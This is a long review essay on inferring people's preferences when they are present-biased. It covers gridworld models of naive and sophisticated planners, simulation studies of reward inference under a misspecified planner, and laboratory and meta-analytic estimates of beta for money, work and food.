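The reported 95% margin of ±7 points on the 54% looks too small. For 50 people giving one answer each, the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 50) ≈ 0.07, so 7 points is one standard error and the 95% margin should be about 14, giving an interval from 40% to 68%. If all 50 had answered by tossing a coin, 27 or more would have said "café" about a third of the time. A margin of 7 points would be right for roughly 195 independent answers, but even then the interval would run from 47% to 61% and include an even split.

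So the experiment does not establish that most people would infer a preference for the café. It does count against the idea that everyone assumes the most frequent choice is the preferred one, since about half the participants did not. The paper's claim that it found little support for that rule seems too strong, since 23 of the 50 participants gave the answer the rule predicts.

The closeness of 54% and 59% is not very informative either, because 54% is a share of people and 59% is a degree of belief. If every participant had thought the café preference 59% likely and named the more likely option, all 50 would have said "café". The two numbers should match only if people answer in proportion to their beliefs, or if their beliefs happen to differ so that about 59% of them find the café preference more likely.

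### Human judgement as a yardstick

*AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar, 2016), a progress report on the grant that funded this work, explains that the researchers assumed human judgement to be a "gold standard" for simple everyday situations. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The assumption has some support, because people spend much of their lives working out what others want and preference-learning algorithms were primitive at the time. If nearly everyone saw temptation where a model found none, the model would probably be missing something.

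The model's agreement with the judges is weaker evidence that the model is right. The researchers designed the paths to illustrate naive and sophisticated planning, so there was no real person whose values could be compared with the judges' answers. The model and the judges could agree because they share the same mistaken theory of temptation.

The word "prefers" is also ambiguous. The model ranks the restaurants by total undiscounted utility, which amounts to the long-run criterion, but at the junction Alice prefers the doughnut. A participant who shares Bernheim's doubts about favouring the long-run self could understand her behaviour correctly and still reasonably say that she prefers doughnuts.

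It would also help to know how well simpler accounts match the judges. In *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum tested another Bayesian model of preference learning with adult participants and compared it with heuristic alternatives. In the doughnut study, a rule that mixed counting choices with guessing could have produced a split close to 54%. Evans and colleagues list two priorities for later work, finding an alternative to human judgement and using more realistic settings.

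### From doughnuts to procrastination

Evans and colleagues soon applied the method to procrastination in a 2015 workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*. In their example, someone can promise to comment on a friend's paper. Writing the comments lowers the person's utility by 1, and each day the promise goes unfulfilled lowers it slightly. Once the comments are done, the person receives a reward of R every day until the paper is due. The observed agent promises immediately and then does nothing for the remaining seven days.

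An undiscounted planner without noise never promises and then fails to deliver, because it would be better off not promising. With eight days, the work can pay off on six of them, so this planner does it promptly if R is above about 0.17 and otherwise never promises. If the penalty for an unfulfilled promise is negligible, a short calculation shows that a naive agent with k = 1 will promise and never deliver for any R between about 0.38 and 1, so it can leave the comments unwritten even when they are worth nearly six times the effort of writing them.

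Evans and colleagues compared a model that assumes optimal planning with one that also allows naive discounting. Both inferred a low R from the seven days of inaction, but the second inferred a higher one because a large k could explain part of the delay. The first model also had to infer a lot of noise. Kumar reports that Evans and colleagues concluded that the errors from assuming optimality can become arbitrarily bad. But the behaviour was invented, so the comparison shows how the inferences differ but doesn't show which would be more accurate for a real procrastinator.

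The online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan (reproduced in a StampyAI dataset), has an example that includes prediction. An agent has ten days to do a task that costs 1. The reward is unknown, with possible values of 0.5 and 2 to 8, and it shrinks by 0.1 for each day of delay. The agent waits eight days and then does the work at the last opportunity. One model assumes no discounting, and the other gives equal prior probability to five values of k, including zero.

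Just before the last opportunity, the undiscounted model puts the probability that the agent will do the work at only 0.005. By then it assigns almost all its probability to a reward of 0.5, which is less than the cost. The only other explanation it allows is that the agent chooses more or less at random, and an agent choosing by coin flip would wait eight times in a row with a probability of only 1/256. The model that allows discounting puts the probability of work at about 0.2. It is no higher because the agent may still be an undiscounted planner who doesn't care, or may be too biased to work even at the last opportunity.

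When the agent does the work, the undiscounted model's conclusions change drastically. It now infers that the reward is well above the cost and that the agent is extremely noisy. The other model also infers a higher reward than before, but its noise estimate hardly changes. As in the earlier ten-day example, allowing an exponential δ below 1 would not have helped the undiscounted model much.

The discounting model's log loss is 1.6, much better than the undiscounted model's 5.3, but both are worse than the 0.69 of a coin toss. These scores also come from a single event in a sequence invented for the textbook to represent typical human behaviour. If the invented agent had never done the work, the undiscounted model would have scored better.

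Kumar quotes the project's original plan, which was to test the algorithms on real-world data and compare their inferences with people's own judgements about their preferences. The two papers in the progress report use constructed scenarios instead. A brief search found no later study that fits naive, sophisticated and exponential planners to routes that people chose in a gridworld. Such a study would need to give participants real food or real effort as they moved around the map, because points converted to money afterwards would give them nothing to enjoy at the moment of choice.

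## Simulated demonstrators: the cost of assuming the wrong planner

In the doughnut-shop gridworld, Evans and colleagues could only compare their inferences with other people's judgements. A researcher who programs the demonstrator (the agent whose behaviour the analyst observes) can measure the error directly. They pick a reward and a planner, generate behaviour from them, hide the reward from the inference method and check how much of it the method recovers. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, explain that this is hard to do with real people because asking them for their rewards only helps if the experimenter already knows which biases affect their answers.

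The researcher also picks the bias, though, so simulations can show how much assuming the wrong planner harms preference inference, but not which planner people use.

### What a wrong planner costs

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses random 14 × 14 gridworlds in which seven squares carry a reward or a penalty and moves sometimes slip sideways. Its naive and sophisticated demonstrators follow the design of Evans and colleagues, so they discount hyperbolically and respond to tempting squares much as Alice and Beth did to doughnuts. Each demonstrator has a version that always takes the action it values most and a noisy version that chooses by softmax.

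Shah and colleagues asked whether an analyst could learn the planner from data instead of assuming one. They used a value iteration network, a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Its layers imitate ten rounds of a standard planning calculation, which updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours. The network is differentiable, so an analyst who knows the reward can use gradient descent to adjust the weights until the network's policy matches the demonstrator's. With the weights fixed, the analyst can adjust the reward in the same way.

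One version of the method learns a network's weights from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then infers the rewards behind 1,000 others. Another version, which has no known rewards, starts from a network trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts both the weights and the rewards to fit the demonstrations. The comparison methods train the same network to imitate either an optimal agent or a noisily rational "Boltzmann" agent, which uses softmax choice, and keep its weights fixed while inferring the reward.

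They scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and measuring how much true reward the resulting behaviour earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, none known (joint) | Learned, none known (alternating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 86.2 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
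| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 83.6 |
| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 88.4 |
| Noisy naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 82.5 |
| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 80.1 |

The last two columns differ in whether training adjusts weights and rewards together (joint) or in turn (alternating). Shah and colleagues describe their main method without known rewards as joint, and their text gives it a score of 86.2 with an optimal demonstrator. That score appears in the alternating column, so the two labels may be swapped.

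Without noise, present bias barely affects the analyst's score. An analyst who assumes an optimal planner scores about 87 whether the demonstrator is optimal, naive or sophisticated. Shah and colleagues suggest that the analyst only needs to identify the best square, because a planner that knows where it is can go there and stay. Mistakes about what else the demonstrator values therefore have little effect on the score.

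The effect of assuming the wrong planner is clearer when the demonstrators are noisy. An analyst who assumes a Boltzmann planner scores 90.7 when that is correct, but 77.3 for the noisy naive demonstrator and 74.5 for the noisy sophisticated one. All three demonstrators use a softmax choice rule, so the loss of 13 to 16 points seems to come from the discounting. Getting the noise wrong can lower the score far more, to 8.5 when a Boltzmann demonstrator is treated as optimal.

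Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was much smaller than the loss from using an approximate network instead of an exact planner. An exact time-consistent planner scored 96.1 and 96.7 on the noise-free naive and sophisticated demonstrators, better than any learned planner. On the noisy versions, it scored only about 48, while the planner learned from known rewards scored more than 98. The conclusion therefore depends on how noisy the demonstrator is. Analysts of real people are also unlikely to have the 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards used to learn that planner.

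The loss from approximation also depends on the networks available in 2019. Chan and colleagues avoided this loss by using exact planners and exact Bayesian inference in small random environments. Each environment has ten states, two actions and three unknown rewards with four possible values each, which makes 64 candidate reward functions. They measured log loss, the average negative log of the posterior probability given to the true reward function. An analyst who ignores the demonstrator's behaviour has a log loss of log 64 ≈ 4.16. They found that treating a biased demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational can be worse than ignoring its behaviour.

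They illustrate the problem on a frozen lake, a 5 × 5 grid with holes to avoid and two reward squares. A demonstrator that plans at most four steps ahead can't plan far enough to reach the top reward, so it walks to the bottom one. An analyst who assumes a far-sighted Boltzmann planner concludes that the bottom reward is worth nearly as much as the top one, or more. The demonstrator would take the same path even if the top reward were much larger.

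In many cases, Chan and colleagues did better by modeling the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, than by assuming a Boltzmann planner. Mixing up two kinds of short-sightedness, a limited horizon and a low δ, also did less harm than assuming none.

An easier repair is to keep the far-sighted planner and fit α, which sets how noisy its choices are. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested this on simulated demonstrators with a low δ, using a 10 × 10 grid whose squares have four colours, each with an unknown reward. The analyst estimated α from behaviour under known rewards, then used it to infer unknown ones. This gave better rewards than leaving α at 1, probably because a lower α treats each puzzling step as weaker evidence. But the analyst often did much worse than one who knew the true bias. For demonstrators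 that combined a low δ with a focus on peak rewards, the average regret (the share of the possible gain over random behaviour that the analyst loses) was 0.37 with the default α, 0.11 with the fitted α and 0.05 with the true model.

### When a biased demonstrator reveals more

Chan and colleagues found that a biased demonstrator can reveal more about its reward than a perfectly rational one, if the analyst models the bias correctly.

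The one-off task from earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose doing the task means losing 6 units of utility today for a reward of either 8 or 12 tomorrow, and the person chooses without noise. An exponential planner with δ = 1 does the task in both cases, so an analyst can't infer the reward from the choice. A present-biased person with β = 0.6 values the reward at 4.8 or 7.2 today and does the task only if the reward is 12. An analyst who knows β can therefore tell which reward it is, but one who assumes β = 1 and sees the person skip the task concludes that the reward is below 6, which rules out both possible values.

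But if the possible rewards are 5 and 8, the exponential planner does the task only for 8, which reveals the true reward, while the present-biased person skips it either way. Bias changes the reward at which a person starts doing the task, which helps the analyst only if the new threshold separates possible rewards that the old one did not.

In the frozen lake environment, a demonstrator's planning bias can make its rewards easier to infer. Moves go as intended 80% of the time and sideways otherwise, falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10, and each of the two rewards is worth between 0 and 4. Suppose the larger reward is worth 4 and the smaller is worth either 1 or 0. A rational demonstrator detours around the hole towards the larger reward in both cases. A demonstrator that plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward when it is worth 1 but not when it is worth 0, so an observer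 can tell from its path whether the smaller reward has any value.

Chan and colleagues also tested a simulated driver who wants to merge between two slower cars. The driver's reward puts an unknown weight, one of four possible values, on keeping to a target speed. The driver plans a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first step, and then plans again. The analyst knows how many steps ahead the driver plans.

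| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

Ignoring the behaviour would give a log loss of log 4 ≈ 1.386, so the driver who looks seven steps ahead, and merges whatever the weight, reveals almost nothing. The more short-sighted drivers leave the road to overtake when the weight is high enough, and merge otherwise. The expected log loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693 if this splits the four weights into two pairs, or ¾ log 3 ≈ 0.824 if it separates one weight from the other three. The reported losses are very close to these values, so the advantage may come entirely from one extra distinction between the possible rewards.

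The researchers also ran an approximate method that returns a single estimate of the reward weights. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights, where 1 means they are proportional, fell from 0.999 at three steps to 0.350 at seven. They started the search at the true weights, so these results are probably better than an analyst could expect in practice. Driving based on the poor seven-step estimate still scored 0.856, where 1 is optimal and 0 is driving straight at constant speed.

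In the random environments, all but one type of bias revealed more than rational behaviour did at one or more strengths. Chan and colleagues compared each type at its best strength, and many other strengths made inference worse, so the result does not show that bias usually helps. Shah and colleagues' noisy naive and sophisticated demonstrators scored 98.5 and 98.8, against 91.4 for the Boltzmann demonstrator. This could be another case of bias helping inference, but they did not test that explanation.

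### How reward error grows with model error

Planner models will always be slightly wrong, so it matters whether small errors can have large consequences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this with demonstrators who discount too steeply. On an 8 × 4 grid, a goal worth 3 lies beyond walls and lava, and a nearer waypoint is worth 1. The analyst infers the value of the goal assuming δ = 0.98, but the demonstrator plans with a lower δ.

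Suppose the waypoint is three steps away and the goal ten, and ignore noise and slips. The demonstrator prefers the waypoint if 3δ^7 < 1, which holds when δ is below about 0.855. An analyst who sees this choice and assumes δ = 0.98 infers that the goal is worth less than 1/0.98^7 ≈ 1.15, when it is worth 3.

Hong and colleagues measured the error in the planner model by its policy divergence, D. At each state, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average log of the ratio of the two probabilities) between the demonstrator's action probabilities and those the assumed planner would produce from the true reward. D is the average over the states the demonstrator visits. In all three gridworlds they tested, a larger error in δ produced a larger D, and the reward error grew less than proportionally with D.

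They also proved a bound:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) · D

It requires two assumptions. First, a single reward must explain the data best under the true planner, which excludes cases where even unlimited data can't distinguish between rewards. Second, the log-probability of each action must be strongly concave in the reward parameters under both the true and the assumed planner, where c measures how sharply it curves.

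The bound holds, ignoring sampling error, because the true reward can't fit the behaviour much worse than the inferred one. Under the assumed planner, the true reward fits worse than the demonstrator's own probabilities by exactly D. No reward can fit better than those probabilities, so the inferred reward fits at most D better than the true one. Because the fit is strongly concave, it falls by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the best-fitting reward. The squared distance between the true and inferred rewards is therefore at most 2D/c.

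The concavity assumption rules out an action that is attractive at low and high values of a reward but not in between. Hong and colleagues construct a 3 × 3 grid where an action follows this pattern, and Beth's walk to lunch is a present-biased example. When D1 is closed, Beth takes the short route to eat doughnuts at D2 if the café's utility is below 9. Between 9 and 15, she takes the long route to avoid temptation. Above 15, she takes the short route again because she can trust herself to walk past D2. Her setting off along the short route is therefore evidence for two separate ranges of utility, so the bound does not apply to her.

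Hong and colleagues show that without such an assumption, when actions are continuous, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed planner and still lead the analyst to infer a badly wrong reward. Their construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data set, so such a case seems unlikely to arise naturally.

For errors in discounting, they also bound D itself:

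D ≤ 2|A| R_max |δ_a − δ_d| / ((1 − δ_a)(1 − δ_d))

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and δ_a and δ_d are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, δ_a = 0.98 and δ_d = 0.90, the limit is 1,600. Any planner model that gives every action a probability of at least 1% has a divergence of no more than 4.6, so the formula is far too loose to estimate the divergence in a real case. It does show that the divergence goes to zero as δ_a approaches δ_d.

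Hong and colleagues added a test with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The reward to infer was the pad's location. They trained a policy to imitate the players and found that the error in the inferred location fell as the assumed policy moved closer to the imitation policy. This is encouraging evidence from real behaviour, but it is of little use for learning how people discount, because the players' obvious mistake was failing to allow for gravity.

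### Good fit, wrong reward

An analyst cannot calculate D without knowing the true reward. In the earlier task with c = 8, v = 10 and β = 0.7, an exponential planner with the true reward would do the task on the day with probability 0.88, while the person does it with probability 0.27. The divergence is about 1.0. The analyst never sees this disagreement, because the exponential model fits the person's choices perfectly with an inferred reward of 7. The bound therefore does not imply that a model that predicts well has inferred nearly the right reward.

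Shah and colleagues' experiments show how much the two can differ. They used the planners and rewards they had inferred to predict the demonstrators' actions in new gridworlds with the same rewards but different walls. The most accurate method started from an untrained network and adjusted the network's weights and the inferred rewards together.

| Method | Naive: actions predicted | Naive: reward obtained | Sophisticated: actions predicted | Sophisticated: reward obtained |
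|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training from scratch | 71.1% | 2.6% | 71.2% | 2.6% |
| Learned, some rewards known | 58.6% | 91.1% | 59.3% | 91.8% |
| Assumed optimal | 60.1% | 86.4% | 60.5% | 87.5% |
| Exact time-consistent planner | 24.9% | 96.1% | 24.9% | 96.7% |

The best predictor is almost useless for inferring what the demonstrator wants, while the worst one recovers the most reward. Training from scratch does not force the network to represent rewards in the usual way. It could, for example, learn to treat low numbers as high rewards and assign the lowest number to the demonstrator's favourite square. It would still predict well, but a planner maximising the inferred reward would go to the wrong places.

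The 2.6% score could be a mistake in the table, because the same number appears for all twelve demonstrators in the study. But the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the alternating version without the initial training also predicted about 61% of the naive and sophisticated demonstrators' actions and obtained slightly less than zero reward.

These held-out maps are a harder test than new choices on the old maps, but the wrong reward still scores better on them. A method can do well on them by learning a flexible rule for translating its own rewards into behaviour. We would learn more about values from the test if the planner had to work with rewards the analyst knew independently.

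Ghosal and colleagues found a similar failure with a simpler model. When the demonstrator's δ was only 0.1, a far-sighted planner with a fitted α could match its behaviour closely, and the best α hardly varied from one reward to another. But nearly every candidate reward matched the behaviour about equally well, so the analyst could not identify the true one. Using the correct δ gave a better estimate of the reward from the same demonstrations.

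### Recovering the discount function

Most of these demonstrators are short-sighted but not present-biased. Hong and colleagues' demonstrators discount exponentially, as do Ghosal and colleagues' myopic ones, so their plans never reverse. Planning a fixed number of steps ahead can cause reversals, but often in the opposite direction from present bias. An agent may head for a small reward, then turn towards a larger one once it falls within the agent's planning horizon.

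Even Chan and colleagues' "hyperbolic" demonstrator does not procrastinate. It uses an update rule from earlier work that divides the value of a future state, V, by 1 + kV. When the rule is applied repeatedly, a single reward r that is t steps further away is worth r/(1 + ktr), instead of the usual r/(1 + kt). With k = 1, one extra step removes half the value of a reward of 1 but 91% of the value of a reward of 10. Because V/(1 + kV) always rises with V, adding the same delay to two certain rewards never changes which one the demonstrator prefers.

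Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that such rules account for time only indirectly, through the size of the value, and so cannot be used to recover a given discount function from behaviour. Their method treats time explicitly and infers the discounting when the reward is known, which reverses the usual problem.

Their agent discounts because the opportunity to earn rewards may end at any moment, with a risk that is constant but unknown. The longer it survives, the lower it believes the risk to be. For a suitable prior belief, the weight on a reward at time t is

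S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/b)^a

where a and b describe the belief. This is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1/b when a = 1. In one of the simulated tasks, where the agent can spend its income or invest it, a = 3 and b = 1. At the start, waiting one unit of time reduces the value of a reward by 88%. After nine units, waiting one more reduces it by only 25%, so the agent spends at first and invests later.

To infer a and b, the analyst looks at the moments when the agent switches actions. The two actions must be equally good at a switch, so the method searches for parameters that make their values as close as possible across all the observed switches. Schultheis and colleagues added noise to the switching times and calculated the mismatch between the values over a grid of parameters. The mismatch was low near the true parameters, both in the investment task and in one where an agent moves along a line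 between a small nearby reward and a large distant one.

The agent switches from spending to investing, which is the reverse of procrastination. It also follows its original plan throughout, because it measures time from a fixed starting point rather than from the current moment.

The method shows that the timing of behaviour can be enough to recover a discount function when the reward is known. Schultheis and colleagues intended to apply it to human experiments, where an experimenter can come closer to knowing the reward by setting the payments and the work. Of the demonstrators in these studies, only Shah and colleagues' naive and sophisticated agents have the kind of present bias that could make a person put off a task, and those agents were simulated.

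## Laboratory choices over money and work

Laboratory experiments study real people instead of the simulated demonstrators. The experimenter sets the payments, the work and the dates, so people's choices have fewer possible explanations than Alice's walk to lunch. Most experiments use one of two designs to estimate β and δ, and the estimates depend considerably on whether people are choosing between amounts of money or amounts of work.

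### Price lists and convex budgets

A price list is a page of choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. In *On Measuring Time Preferences*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger (2013) asked students to choose between $20 in five weeks and a smaller amount today, which fell row by row from $19 to $18, $17, $16, $14 and $11.

Suppose someone takes the money today in the first three rows and waits in the other three. They prefer $17 today to $20 in 35 days, but would rather have the $20 than $16 today. If utility is proportional to money, βδ^35 lies between 0.80 and 0.85. A second list moves both payments five weeks further away, so β multiplies both and cancels out. If the same person takes the sooner payment only in the first row, δ^35 lies between 0.90 and 0.95. Dividing the first range by the second puts β between 0.84 and 0.94. The rows are too far apart to detect a slight present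 bias in one person, since someone who switched at $16 in both lists could have any β from 0.94 to 1.06.

Each extra dollar may also add less utility than the one before, as it does when the utility of x dollars is x^γ with γ below 1. With γ = 0.55, the same answers imply that βδ^35 is between 0.88 and 0.91 and β is between 0.91 and 0.97. An analyst who assumes γ = 1 when it is lower therefore overstates both impatience and present bias.

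One remedy is to measure γ separately, using gambles. The students in Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger's experiment also chose between a safe gamble, which paid $10.39 or $8.31, and a risky one, which paid $20 or $0.52. The chance of the higher prize rose from row to row, and more cautious students switched to the risky gamble later. Economists call the combination of these gambles with choices between earlier and later payments a double price list.

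The other design lets people split the money. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, introduced it as the convex time budget. Each dollar a person gives up at the sooner date adds P dollars at the later one, so with a budget of $20 the sooner payment x and the later payment y satisfy Px + y = 20. If the dates are d days apart, the best split is

log(x / y) = (log P + d log δ + log β) / (γ − 1)

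where the log β term appears only if the sooner date is today. The response to P reveals γ, the response to the length of the delay reveals δ, and any extra shift when the sooner date becomes today reveals β.

For example, with γ = 0.5, δ = 1 and P = 1.25, a person dividing money between two future dates takes $7.11 at the sooner date and $11.11 at the later one. If the sooner date is today and β is 0.9, they take $7.95 today and $10.06 later.

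As γ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, and the person should put nearly everything on one date. When Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger offered students six possible splits per budget, the students put everything on one date 88% of the time, and 35 of the 58 students in the analysis never split a payment. The formula can't be used when x or y is zero, so the researchers replaced $0 with $0.01 and checked the result with two other estimation methods.

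All the methods, including those that used price lists, gave a β between 0.99 and 1.01. The students were impatient, with estimated discount rates from 47% to 102% a year, but they discounted a delay starting today no more than an equal delay starting later. Andreoni and Sprenger had also found time-consistent discounting with their original version. On this evidence, an exponential planner describes choices about money well.

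### Work instead of money

A person can receive money on one day and spend it on another, but a dull task is unpleasant while they are doing it. Effort experiments are therefore closer than money experiments to the one-off task with c = 8, in which the analyst found β by comparing decisions made on the day with those made in advance.

In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) asked the same people to divide both work and money between dates. Participants divided tasks such as transcribing blurred letters between two dates, first in advance and again once the earlier date had arrived. The estimated β was 0.89 for work, clearly below 1, and 0.99 for money. Present bias in the work decisions also helped predict who wanted a binding commitment to their earlier plan. This is modest evidence that the estimate captures something real, because the estimation did not use demand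 for commitment.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) asked 100 participants how many transcription tasks they would do at various wages, immediately or on later dates, and had them predict their own future choices. The estimated β was 0.81 to 0.84, but participants seemed to expect their own β to be 1.00 to 1.01. They therefore behaved like naive agents and worked less than they had predicted. Fedyk (2024) found similar values, with a β of 0.82 to 0.86 and an expected β of 1.03 to 1.05. However, her participants expected other people to have a β of 0.87, which was close to the estimated β.

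In both designs, the payment always came after the work, so people never made choices about immediate money. The analyst therefore cannot separate how much a person discounts a future payment from how much they value the payment itself. Both studies dealt with this by assuming the same β for money and work.

A newer online experiment drops that assumption. It ran for three days and paid everyone on the third, whichever day they worked. Comparing decisions made on the same day about work for that day and for a later day gives β for effort. Comparing same-day decisions on day 2, when the payment is still to come, with same-day decisions on day 3 gives β for money. Participants chose how many jobs to do, from 3 to 13, at wages of 1 to 9 pence per job. The first job took one transcription, the second took two, and so on, so each extra job paid less per transcription.

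People chose 14% more transcriptions for a later day than for the same day. When they predicted their own future choices, they foresaw about three-quarters of this gap.

A rough calculation converts such a gap into an estimate of β. Present bias makes later work seem less burdensome, which in this model has the same effect as raising the wage from w to w/β. Moving work to a later day added 0.52 jobs, and an extra penny of wage added 0.42, so the delay had the same effect as raising the average wage of 5 pence by about 1.24 pence. That implies a β of 5/6.24, or about 0.80.

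The full model's estimate of β was 0.70 when δ was free and 0.79 when δ was fixed at 1. These estimates depend on how quickly the work becomes more unpleasant. With the fitted curve, a β of 0.70 increases the chosen amount of work by only about 12%. If unpleasantness rose with the square of the number of transcriptions, the same 12% would imply a β of about 0.84.

For money, the estimates of β ranged from 0.93 to 1.09, and none differed significantly from 1. A model with separate β values for money and work fitted significantly better than one with a shared β, although the models were compared on the data used to fit them.

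The exclusion of some participants weakens the result for effort. The researchers analysed 80 of the 108 people who answered everything. They dropped some of the others for repeatedly making implausible choices, which included doing less work on a later day than on an earlier one. A person biased towards the future would do that, so the exclusions may have lowered the estimate of β.

The expected β of 0.80 to 0.88 also suggests partial naivety, but the estimate is imprecise. In the model with separate parameters and a free δ, it was not significantly different from either the actual β or 1. The experiment therefore does not establish whether people foresaw their bias fully, partly or hardly at all.

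An analyst who saw only the same-day choices and assumed an exponential planner would make the same kind of error as in the one-off task. If the person's β were 0.70 to 0.79, the analyst would infer that the transcriptions were 27% to 43% more unpleasant, relative to the pay, than the advance choices imply.

### Why money may hide present bias

A person's preference about when to receive money may have little to do with when they want to enjoy it. Someone who can borrow at 20% a year should wait for any payment that grows faster than that, however present-biased they are, and borrow to pay for tonight's dinner. The five-week price lists offered annualized returns of 65% to 4,276%. Anyone who borrowed this way would always wait, and an observer could infer nothing about β from their choices.

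Most people, though, seem to treat each payment in an experiment as if they would consume it when it arrived. In *How soon is now?*, Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020) used convex budgets, which let people split money between an earlier and a later date, with 494 adults in Nairobi. The typical total payment was more than four times the typical day's spending. The great majority of participants with substantial savings sometimes split the money even when waiting four weeks would have more than doubled it. Participants were also no more likely to move money towards days on which they expected to be short of cash.

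If so, present bias should appear in choices about money, as long as the sooner payment is immediate. Andreoni and Sprenger put their same-day cheques in campus mailboxes by the end of the working day. This made the early and late payments equally inconvenient, but the same-day payment could arrive hours after the choice.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested whether a delay of a few hours affects estimates of present bias by sending payments to participants' phones. One group received same-day payments as they left the session and could exchange them for cash at a shop across the street. The other group received same-day payments near the close of business. The estimated β was 0.90 to 0.92 with immediate payment and above 0.99 with end-of-day payment, a statistically significant difference.

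This is awkward for an analyst who uses the quasi-hyperbolic model with periods of one day, because both groups were choosing between today and later. The model does not specify how long the present lasts. If it lasts an hour or two, an experiment that pays in the evening, as the three-day experiment did, can miss present bias entirely. *Working over Time* paid cash at the end of the session and still found a β of 0.99, although its participants took slightly more money at the sooner date when that date was today.

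The choice of participants may also matter. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020), in *Present Bias for Monetary and Dietary Rewards*, suggest that students at leading universities have less trouble with self-control than most people. They recruited 697 teenagers from relatively poor backgrounds in four Chinese high schools and offered them money, a healthy snack such as almonds and an unhealthy one such as Skittles. In week one the teenagers divided rewards between weeks two and five, and in week two they made the same decisions again, when the sooner reward was available that day.

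The estimated β was 0.65 for money, 0.69 for healthy food and 0.71 for unhealthy food, so the students were at least as present-biased about money as about food. The money estimates also predicted behaviour outside the experiment better than the food estimates did. Students who were more present-biased about money were more likely to drink alcohol and had lower grades. These correlations support the measure but do not show that present bias caused the drinking or the lower grades.

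Risk can distort the estimates in either direction. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) point out in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* that the present is certain, while the future is not. Someone who doubts that a later payment will arrive may take the sooner one out of caution and look present-biased. When they varied the risk directly, people's choices seemed to fit a specific preference for certainty.

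Many experiments remove some of that certainty even from immediate choices, because they carry out only one randomly chosen decision. On the last day of the three-day experiment, each decision had a 1 in 15 chance of counting. Reddinger (2025) had people divide 30 to 50 minutes of work between two weeks, either two days ahead or when the work was imminent, and found far greater present bias when their choice was certain to be carried out. If this result holds up, the usual practice of carrying out one random decision makes people look more time-consistent than they are when a choice is sure to count.

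| Experiment | What people chose | β | β people expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and colleagues | Money, by cheque | 0.99–1.01 | – |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Money, paid at once | 0.90–0.92 | – |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Money, end of day | above 0.99 | – |
| Cheung and colleagues | Money | 0.65 | – |
| Cheung and colleagues | Food | 0.69–0.71 | – |
| *Working over Time* | Money | 0.99 | – |
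| *Working over Time* | Work | 0.89 | – |
| Augenblick and Rabin | Work for later pay | 0.81–0.84 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Fedyk | Work for later pay | 0.82–0.86 | 1.03–1.05 |
| Three-day experiment | Money | 0.93–1.09 | 0.95–1.04 |
| Three-day experiment | Work | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 |

### Averages across many experiments

In a meta-analysis, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used convex time budgets. People were present-biased on average, more so for work than for money. In the money studies, the result also depended on how long a "current" payment took to arrive.

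Imai, Rutter and Camerer also checked for selective reporting, which happens when researchers or journals favour some results over others. One sign of it is that imprecise studies, which need a large effect to reach significance, report stronger present bias than precise ones. They found a modest tendency of this kind, and the difference between money and other rewards shrank once they corrected for it.

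Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021) searched more widely, included other designs, and collected 81 estimates from 62 papers. The average β was 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. They too found signs that the literature overstates present bias, and correcting for this raised the overall average β to 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 0.92.

The exponential planner model therefore still looks wrong on average after these corrections. But estimates varied greatly with the participants, the place and the method, so an analyst who applied 0.87 from the literature to a new group of people or a new kind of choice could be far from the true value.

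### Predicting choices the models had not seen

Few laboratory studies have directly tested whether a present-biased model predicts new choices better than an exponential one, and estimates of β below 1 do not show that it does. Andreoni and colleagues compared their two measurement methods by fitting each one to each student separately and then predicting that student's other answers.

| Parameters from | Price-list choices predicted | Convex-budget choices predicted |
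|---|---|---|
| Double price list | 89% | 16% |
| Convex budgets | 86% | 75% |

The convex-budget parameters predicted choices on the price lists almost as well as the parameters fitted to those lists. The price-list parameters failed to predict the convex-budget choices when judged against the 17% accuracy of a random guess among six options.

The predictions failed because of a mistake in γ, which describes how people value larger amounts. The gambles gave a value of 0.55, which implies that people would spread their payments over both dates, while the convex budgets gave about 0.95. Present bias played no part in the failure, since both methods put the average β near 1 and so agreed on the type of planner.

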